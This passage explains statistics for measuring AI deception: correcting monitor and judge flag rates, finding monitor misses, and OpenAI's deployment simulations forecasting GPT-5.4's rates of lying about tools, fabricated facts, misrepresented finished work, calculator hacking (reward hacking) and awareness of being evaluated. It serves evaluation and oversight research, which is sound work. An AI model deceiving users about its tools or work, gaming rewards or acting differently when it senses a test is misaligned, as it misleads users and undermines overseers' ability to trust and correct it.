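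The estimate for gpt-5-thinking becomes negative above about 9.6%. The published figures are therefore compatible with any true rate from roughly zero to a little over 2%, even if the recall figure is correct. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing either the make-up of the dataset or the false-positive rate.

The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is more certain. The flagged rate fell by a factor of 2.3, and in every possible row the true rate falls by a larger factor, because subtracting the same number of false alarms from both models' totals removes a larger share of the smaller total. Recall cancels out of the ratio if it is the same for both models.

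### When the behaviour is rarer than the false alarms

The estimator is reliable when F is well above f. If deception occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses and the false-positive rate is 0.4072%, the monitor flags 0.4080% of responses. An analyst can detect that difference of 0.0008 percentage points only if they know the false-positive rate almost exactly.

Suppose the analyst has measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 innocent responses, and the monitor flagged about 41 of them. Chance alone makes the estimated deception rate uncertain by about 0.15 percentage points either way, 150 times the true rate. Reducing that margin to the size of the true rate would take about 220 million responses confirmed as innocent. Running the monitor on more traffic wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the labelled set.

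If the measured false-positive rate exceeds the flagged rate, the estimated deception rate is negative. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others, for a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Wherever GPT-5.4 called less than 3.2% of pairs similar, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero.

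A zero produced this way is weak evidence that the true rate is zero. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be about 2% with the measured error rate, 5% with the lowest plausible one and zero with the highest. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates and resampled papers. Replacing negative estimates with zero also introduces a bias. When the true rate is zero, underestimates no longer cancel overestimates, so the average estimate is above zero.

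### Corrections for language-model judges

Many AI evaluations use a language model as a judge to mark another model's answers right or wrong, or to choose the better of two. A judge makes the same two kinds of error as a monitor, and researchers have recently applied the same correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator for this setting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a standard way to report results, with an error margin that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the smaller human-labelled set used to measure the judge's errors.

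Lee and colleagues show that a monitor's raw flag rate overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is f ÷ (f + 1 − r), where f is the monitor's false-positive rate and r is its recall. For OpenAI's monitor, which has a false-positive rate of 0.41%, this happens at about 2.5%. The raw flag rate for gpt-5-thinking looked accurate because the model's deception rate happened to be near that point. As models improve and their deception rates fall below it, raw flag rates will overstate their deception more and more.

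Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to predict human votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They measured its errors on a random tenth of the votes and estimated six models' win rates on the rest, then repeated this 100 times. Correcting for the measured errors reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

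The researchers also simulated a change in the base rate between the labelled set and the test set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but a method that relied on precision became biased, as did two others that assume both sets have the same mix of cases.

All of these corrections require people to label some responses, so an analyst could skip the judge and count the deceptive responses among those labelled. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when the judge is worth using. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. OpenAI's monitor meets it at a false-positive rate of 0.41% and a true rate of 2%, where the corrected estimate has about half the variance of a simple count from the same number of randomly chosen labelled responses. At a true rate of 0.2%, the corrected estimate has about three times the variance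 of the count, because even a small error in the false-positive rate is large relative to the true rate. An analyst with a random labelled sample would then do better to count the deceptive responses in it and ignore the monitor's flags on the rest.

A more basic objection is that recall and the false-positive rate may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when an analyst measures a judge's errors on one model's answers and uses them to correct another's. The estimator's denominator, r − f, measures how well a judge separates the two kinds of answer, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. In one of Fiedler's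 comparisons, using shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In a simulation with a large enough difference between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

OpenAI gave one recall figure for o3 and gpt-5-thinking together, so this objection applies to its comparison too, but recall would have to differ greatly between the models to overturn the result. If the monitor's false-positive rate is 0.41% and its recall on o3 is 84%, the two models would have equal deception rates only if the monitor caught about a third of gpt-5-thinking's deceptions. That seems unlikely, because in tests that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought was on average more informative to a monitor than o3's.

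### Finding what the monitor missed

Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of flagged responses, but to estimate recall they must also find the deceptions that the monitor missed, which are scattered through all the unflagged traffic.

OpenAI avoided this search by measuring its 84% recall on conversations already known to be deceptive. Obvious cases are easier to find, so recall on known cases may be higher than recall on all cases. Breast cancer screening has a similar problem when researchers measure recall on unusually clear cases. If precision on the traffic is 81%, at least 1.7% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive. The true rate is 2.0% if recall is 84%, and 3.4% if recall is 50%.

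Finding the deceptions a monitor missed is slow when deception is rare. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million responses, and reviewers read all 500 and confirm that 400 are deceptive. If 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged responses is also deceptive, the monitor missed about 100 deceptions. It therefore caught 400 of about 500, a recall of about 80%. But the reviewers don't know how many it missed. To find three misses on average, they would have to read 30,000 unflagged responses, which takes 500 hours at a minute each.

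Three misses are still too few for a precise estimate. Finding exactly three in 30,000 is compatible with about 20 to 290 misses in the full million, and so with a recall between 58% and 95%. There is also a 5% chance that the reviewers find none and conclude that the monitor catches everything.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge 1 innocent response in 1,000 to be deceptive, they will report about 30 false misses in addition to the three real ones, and recall will appear to be 27%. A second reading of the roughly 33 apparent misses would take little work and correct most of this error.

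### Searching where misses are likely

Reviewers can find deceptive responses faster by starting with those more likely to be deceptive. OpenAI found, for example, that production conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain problems, so reading those first would roughly double the number of cases found per hour.

OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a more systematic way to choose which responses to examine. OpenAI says it combines logistic classifiers and reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability, and it needs little enough computation to run on millions of responses. Judging by its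 name, the method presumably runs in a loop. A reasoning model would label a small sample, the classifier would learn from the labels which other responses look suspicious, and the reasoning model would label some of those for the classifier to learn from in turn. The reasoning model then reads only a small part of the traffic. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a similar arrangement in content moderation, where small, fast classifiers choose what a slower reasoning model assesses.

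A sample chosen for being suspicious contains too many deceptions, so its average overestimates the rate. Importance sampling is the standard way to remove this bias. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers sample from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then reweight the results to get an unbiased estimate for the original distribution. Each response's weight is one divided by its chance of selection.

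In the example of a million responses, suppose a classifier marks 20,000 of the unflagged ones as suspicious, and these contain 80 of the 100 misses. The other 980,000 or so contain 20. Reviewers read 2,000 suspicious responses and 8,000 of the rest:

| Group | Responses | Read | Weight | Misses found, on average | Weighted misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
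| Rest | 980,000 | 8,000 | 122.5 | 0.16 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | | 8.16 | 100 |

Without weights, the reviewers would estimate the miss rate at about 8 in 10,000, which is eight times the true rate. With weights, the estimate is correct on average, and reading 10,000 responses gives about the same precision as reading 30,000 chosen at random.

The saving is only threefold, even though misses are about 200 times as dense in the suspicious group, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other group. In about 85% of such samples, the reviewers would find no misses in that other group and would estimate about 80 in total. In the remaining samples, a single miss found there would add 122.5 to the estimate. If a better classifier put 95 of the 100 misses in the suspicious group, and the reviewers divided their reading optimally between the two groups, 10,000 responses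 would give as precise an estimate as nearly 80,000 random ones.

The sample needs to include some unsuspicious responses, even though reviewers hardly ever find deception in them. If these responses had no chance of selection, no weighting could correct for their absence, and the estimate would omit the 20 misses in that group. This matters most for new kinds of deception, because a classifier trained on known cases will tend to give unfamiliar ones low scores.

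Weighting can't correct wrong labels either. If the model that labels the sample reads the same chain of thought as the monitor, both may miss a deception that doesn't show up there. Suppose the million responses contained another 100 deceptions that both missed. The reviewers would still calculate a recall of 80%, but the monitor would have caught only 400 of 600 deceptions, or 67%.

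## Replaying real conversations before release: GPT-5.4

A monitor can measure deception in a model's real traffic only after release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates deception rates beforehand. The company takes conversations that users had with its current model, removes the last reply from each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. The share of the unreleased model's replies that are deceptive is the forecast of its deception rate after release. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, nobody has to guess how often each kind of situation arises.

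OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. From the simulation, it predicted 198 lies about tools, such as invented search results, per 100,000 replies, and it later measured 207. For a behaviour called calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7 per 100,000 and measured 35.

### How the replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a five-step method. The researchers first pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close to ChatGPT's as the researchers can make them. Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers add any important ones, finalize a grading prompt for each category, and count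 the replies that the grader marks. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two sets of rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content or conduct that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment. Eight cover misaligned behaviour, mostly deception. The last covers reasoning in which the model mentions being in an evaluation. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, and for the misaligned behaviours it also read the model's reasoning.

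All the conversations were between ChatGPT's reasoning models and users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files (which their software could not process), and traffic from OpenAI employees, Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, and the API. False reports of finished work may be more common in some of the excluded traffic than in the sample, so the rates don't apply to all of OpenAI's traffic.

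GPT-5.4 writes only the last reply in each replayed conversation, and the earlier replies are GPT-5.2's, so a replay can't show GPT-5.4 defending its own earlier false claims. OpenAI simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

A good match between forecast and outcome is also little evidence that the grader is accurate. If GPT-5 Thinking misses half of all lies about tools, both the 198 and the 207 are half the true rate. Both figures still need to be corrected for recall and false positives.

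### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows forecast and measured rates, in cases per 100,000 replies, for the seven tracked behaviours that most directly mislead a user. The error factor is the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a factor of 2 means the forecast was either double or half the measured rate.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error factor |
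|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stating facts that its reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |

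The seven measured rates for GPT-5.4 add up to 1,113 per 100,000, or about 1.1%. The share of replies with at least one of these behaviours is between 0.32% and 1.1%, because one reply can count in several categories. The forecasts add up to 975, which is only 12% too low because overestimates in some categories offset underestimates in others.

The method did best at predicting lies about tools. Their rate tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. For fabricated facts, the first row of the table, it predicted that the rate would halve, but the rate rose by a fifth. In a product with 10 million such replies a day, a developer relying on that forecast would have expected 12,720 fabrications a day and got 32,230.

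Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model opens its browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. When the researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated audit found the behaviour, so they would have discovered it before release. Old conversations can therefore reveal a behaviour that only the new model has. But this is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence that the audit would find others.

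Chance can't explain the poor forecast of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, its rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three flagged replies, while the true rate would have produced about 70.

### Assuming that nothing changes

OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the measured rates for GPT-5.4 run from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones would have a high correlation.

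For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not pass the stricter test of beating the assumption that the new model would behave like the old one. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the count they later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It lost more on fabricated facts alone than it gained on lying about tools. The median error factor, a simpler measure, is about 1.5 for both methods when calculated from the published rates.

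The simulation did better where behaviour changed more. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

The same problem affects OpenAI's figures for directional accuracy, which is how often a method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. When prohibited-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests were right in 7 of 13 (54%). In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses on large changes were ties, because every model scored zero on extremism.

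Before release, a developer needs to know how often a large predicted change is real. This is the method's precision, as distinct from its recall, which is how often it catches a large real change. The published rates for prohibited content allow a rough estimate of precision. The simulations predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them, though in some cases only slightly.

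### Difficult prompts and real traffic

The difficult prompts in this comparison are real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports GPT-5.4's scores on them, and the table compares those scores with the model's rates in real traffic after release.

| Prohibited content | Rate on difficult prompts | Rate in real traffic, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
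|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | none |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | none |

No single conversion factor would turn the test rates into real ones. Dividing by 61 gives the right rate for sexual content but would overestimate violence twentyfold. No factor can work for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, because their test rates are zero and their real rates are not. The test rates also put the categories in the wrong order. Violence has the second-highest rate on the test but the fifth-highest in real traffic, where sexual content has the highest.

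A separate factor for each category would not solve the problem, because the factors change between models. For hate, the test rate was about 1,030 times the real rate for GPT-5, 420 times for GPT-5.1, 120 times for GPT-5.2 and 146 times for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tried something more flexible. For each category, they fitted a formula to the three earlier models:

log(real rate) = α × log(test rate) + β

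Here α and β are constants chosen to fit that category. The fit is fragile because it uses only three data points to set two constants. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4's test rate fell to zero, the formula predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation's forecast was 12.0. Across the 9 categories, the simulation scored better than the formula in 6.

These ratios all concern prohibited content. OpenAI had no matching set of difficult prompts for the deception categories, so the ratios cannot be used to convert o3's 13% rate of covert actions, or GPT-5's 17% rate on impossible coding tasks, into a rate in ordinary use.

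### When OpenAI fixed the forecasts

OpenAI published an earlier version of the method in December 2025 and piloted it in the GPT-5.4 system card. On March 6, 2026, before the model's release, the researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rules with a public registry, because a forecast is convincing only if nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. They planned to measure real traffic from 7 to 21 days after release.

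They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, more than six weeks after the first set. The tables show these April forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until April 21, so they made the forecasts without knowing the outcome. However, OpenAI did not have the April forecasts when it decided to release the model.

The difference matters because some of the March forecasts were much less accurate. For prohibited sexual content, the system card's figures imply a March forecast of 47 cases per 100,000 replies. The April forecast was 92, and the measured rate was 110. For hate, the system card showed a fall from 27 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 20 with GPT-5.4. The April simulations predicted a rise, and the measured rate more than doubled, from 18 to 39.

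After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They had also made an error in the difficult-prompt formula. After they corrected it, the simulation beat the formula in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8. If the two methods were equally good, an advantage as large as the simulation's would now arise by chance 4.7% of the time, up from 0.6%. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the data. Both corrections weakened the case for their own method, which is some reassurance about how they handled the rest of the analysis.

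### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. The researchers separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that replay the model and the traffic are both correct, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the simulation:

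forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on old traffic ÷ replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic ÷ real rate)

The first factor on the right measures the change in traffic, and the second measures simulation error. The two can partly cancel. If changed traffic halves a forecast and simulation error multiplies it by 1.5, the forecast is only 25% too low.

Simulation error accounted for most of the largest mistakes. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search replayed weeks later may return different results.

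Changes in traffic mattered less, but they could matter more after a bigger change in the product. A replay contains only requests that people made to the old model, so it would miss requests for things only the new model can do. Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

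OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a different remedy, which is to compare one simulation with another. If the simulation doubles the rate of some behaviour in both the old model and the new one, the ratio between them is still correct. A developer can multiply that ratio by the old model's measured rate:

adjusted forecast = old model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate ÷ old model's simulated rate)

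For hate, the simulated rates were 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8. The adjusted forecast for GPT-5.4 is 31, which is closer to the measured 39 than the original forecast of 25. Across the nine categories in the difficult-prompt comparison, this adjustment would have reduced the median error factor for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5 to 1.25, but it would have made a few forecasts worse.

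OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned that removing personal details from conversations might make the grader wrongly flag facts as fabricated. By the time of GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic. It did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, and found median error factors of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those figures measure only simulation error, so the error of a real forecast could be larger.

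### Whether the model can tell

A replayed conversation should be harder for a model to recognise as a test than an invented scenario, because a real user wrote the requests. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model whole conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning in each conversation for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. The "scheming tests" in the table are the suite that OpenAI and Apollo used in their study of o3.

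| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The model seems to have recognised the conventional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

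Simulated traffic is much closer to real use than the conventional tests are. But the small gap between 5.4% and 5.1% doesn't rule out that a model could tell a replay from a real conversation. Almost all the text in a replay is real, so a judge who looks for exam questions will find equally few in both sets. A model might still notice something subtler, such as a tool that returns odd results.

Results from a later model give some reason for concern. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the difference may be that Astra mentions the possibility of evaluation more often in general. OpenAI puts more weight on direct comparisons between simulated and real runs.

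### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents' sessions are harder to replay than chats. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, such as running a program or changing a file, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. The files and services the agent used will have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

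OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes what the computer would have returned. It can look up what happened in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past commands and their results, and use read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. Without these aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

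The researchers used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with the same model, the rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real rates. This is the most important evidence for forecasting, because a simulation can look realistic and still change how often a model misbehaves.

This result covers only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and these may be simpler than the rest. The record of the original task is also less useful when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, as it may well do if it has learned a new way to misbehave. In later comparisons, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one less often, 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.6 Sol had replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, so the decline may reflect a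 better judge rather than a worse simulation.

### WildChat and outside auditors

Outside auditors can't repeat any of this directly because only OpenAI has the conversations. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with its newer models and compared the results with its real traffic.

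Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own conversations. WildChat also predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Even with WildChat's older conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one.

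Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error factor for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

WildChat might also allow comparisons between models from different companies, which don't share private conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check the replies for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to test for serious misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring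 general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, more than any tendency towards serious misbehaviour.

The forecasts were worst for the behaviours most closely connected with agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. For six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, since the six are among those eight. It probably reflects a different way of averaging, in which a few forecasts close to zero produce very large ratios, so it is not suitable as a correction factor. The forecasts for these categories were probably poor because so many conversations in the WildChat sample were short. About two thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

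This is a serious limitation for anyone studying deception, because the six categories (fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty, lies about tools, calculator hacking and false claims of background work) account for 97% of the deception that OpenAI's grader counted in GPT-5.4's real traffic. An outside auditor with WildChat can reasonably estimate how often a model will produce harassment, but has much less evidence about how often it will lie about its work. Sheahan and Carroll propose that AI companies help build newer public collections, with longer conversations and more tool use, and check them against private traffic as OpenAI did with WildChat.

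## Forecasting behaviours too rare to appear in a test

If a developer reads 10,000 randomly chosen replies from a new model and finds no deception, they can rule out high rates of deception but can't conclude that the true rate is zero. A short calculation shows which rates they can rule out.

### The rule of three

If each of n independent replies is deceptive with probability p, the chance of finding no deception is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

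(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many deceptive turns the limit still allows in a billion.

| Clean replies in the test | 95% upper limit on the rate | Deceptive turns allowed per billion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
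| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

OpenAI's deployment simulation replayed about 200,000 conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, so it can't measure behaviours much rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a single occurrence would be a disaster, even 3 billion replies without one are not enough. The rate could still be as high as one per billion replies, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one occurrence in a billion replies.

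The limit is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. The limit is valid only if the grader is perfect and the replies are independent. If the grader catches 84% of deceptions, the limit rises to about 3.6 ÷ n. If the replies come from 2,600 runs of 26 scenarios and are so correlated that they give as much information as 85 independent runs, the limit is about 3.5% instead of 0.12%.

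### Risk concentrated in a few prompts

A tester can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. A model's answers vary from run to run, so each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour.

Two hypothetical models both deceive in 1 reply out of 100,000 on average. Model A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deceiving on every prompt, while Model B has a 10% chance on 1 prompt in 10,000 and no chance on the rest. Each would deceive about 10,000 times in a billion turns, and each has a 90% chance of passing a test of 10,000 prompts answered once. But B's developer could find one of the bad prompts by sampling 100 answers to each test prompt, since a bad prompt would produce about ten deceptive answers, and could then study and fix the cause. B is also easier to exploit, because a user who repeats a bad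 prompt seven times will probably get a deceptive reply.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to predict failures in sets of prompts much larger than the ones they tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, so it counts only prompts that cause the behaviour fairly reliably. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

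aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Over 100,000 prompts, models A and B have almost the same aggregate risk, at 63% and about 65%. But model B's worst-query risk is 10%, compared with 1 in 100,000 for model A, and its behaviour frequency at a threshold of 5% is 1 in 10,000, compared with zero for model A.

### Extending a straight line

To forecast these quantities, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

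score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative, so any forecast score converts back into a valid probability. They then rank the prompts by score, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it:

log(share of prompts) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n should reach. That score is the forecast of worst-query risk for n prompts.

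Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a line. Its central theorem says that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws approaches one of three types as the number of draws grows. For one type, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share falls almost linearly at high scores. The theorem doesn't establish that elicitation scores are of this type. Jones and colleagues argue that they are by analogy with how regularly language models' prediction errors shrink as training increases, and then check whether the line works.

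Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and finds that the top 1% reach an elicitation probability p of 0.001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.01. In base-10 logarithms, −log p falls by a third, from 3 to 2. Equal steps in the score are equal ratios in −log p, so a straight line predicts that −log p will fall by another third with every further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Share of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
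|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.05 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.13 (forecast) |

The sum of the probabilities along this line implies that the top 1% of prompts would cause about 5 failures in every 100,000 answers. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would have about a 95% chance of seeing no failure. Over 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one failure would be 99%, even though the worst prompt causes a failure only 13% of the time.

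The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. In a set of 1,000, only one prompt represents the top 0.1%. With an elicitation probability of 0.01 for that prompt, the forecast for one in 100,000 was 0.13. It would have been 0.04 if the probability had been 0.005, and 0.29 if it had been 0.02. Fitting the line to ten points makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular test set as a limitation.

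### Results for dangerous information and power-seeking

The misuse experiments covered instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the test and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They ran the experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' base versions, which had not been trained as assistants.

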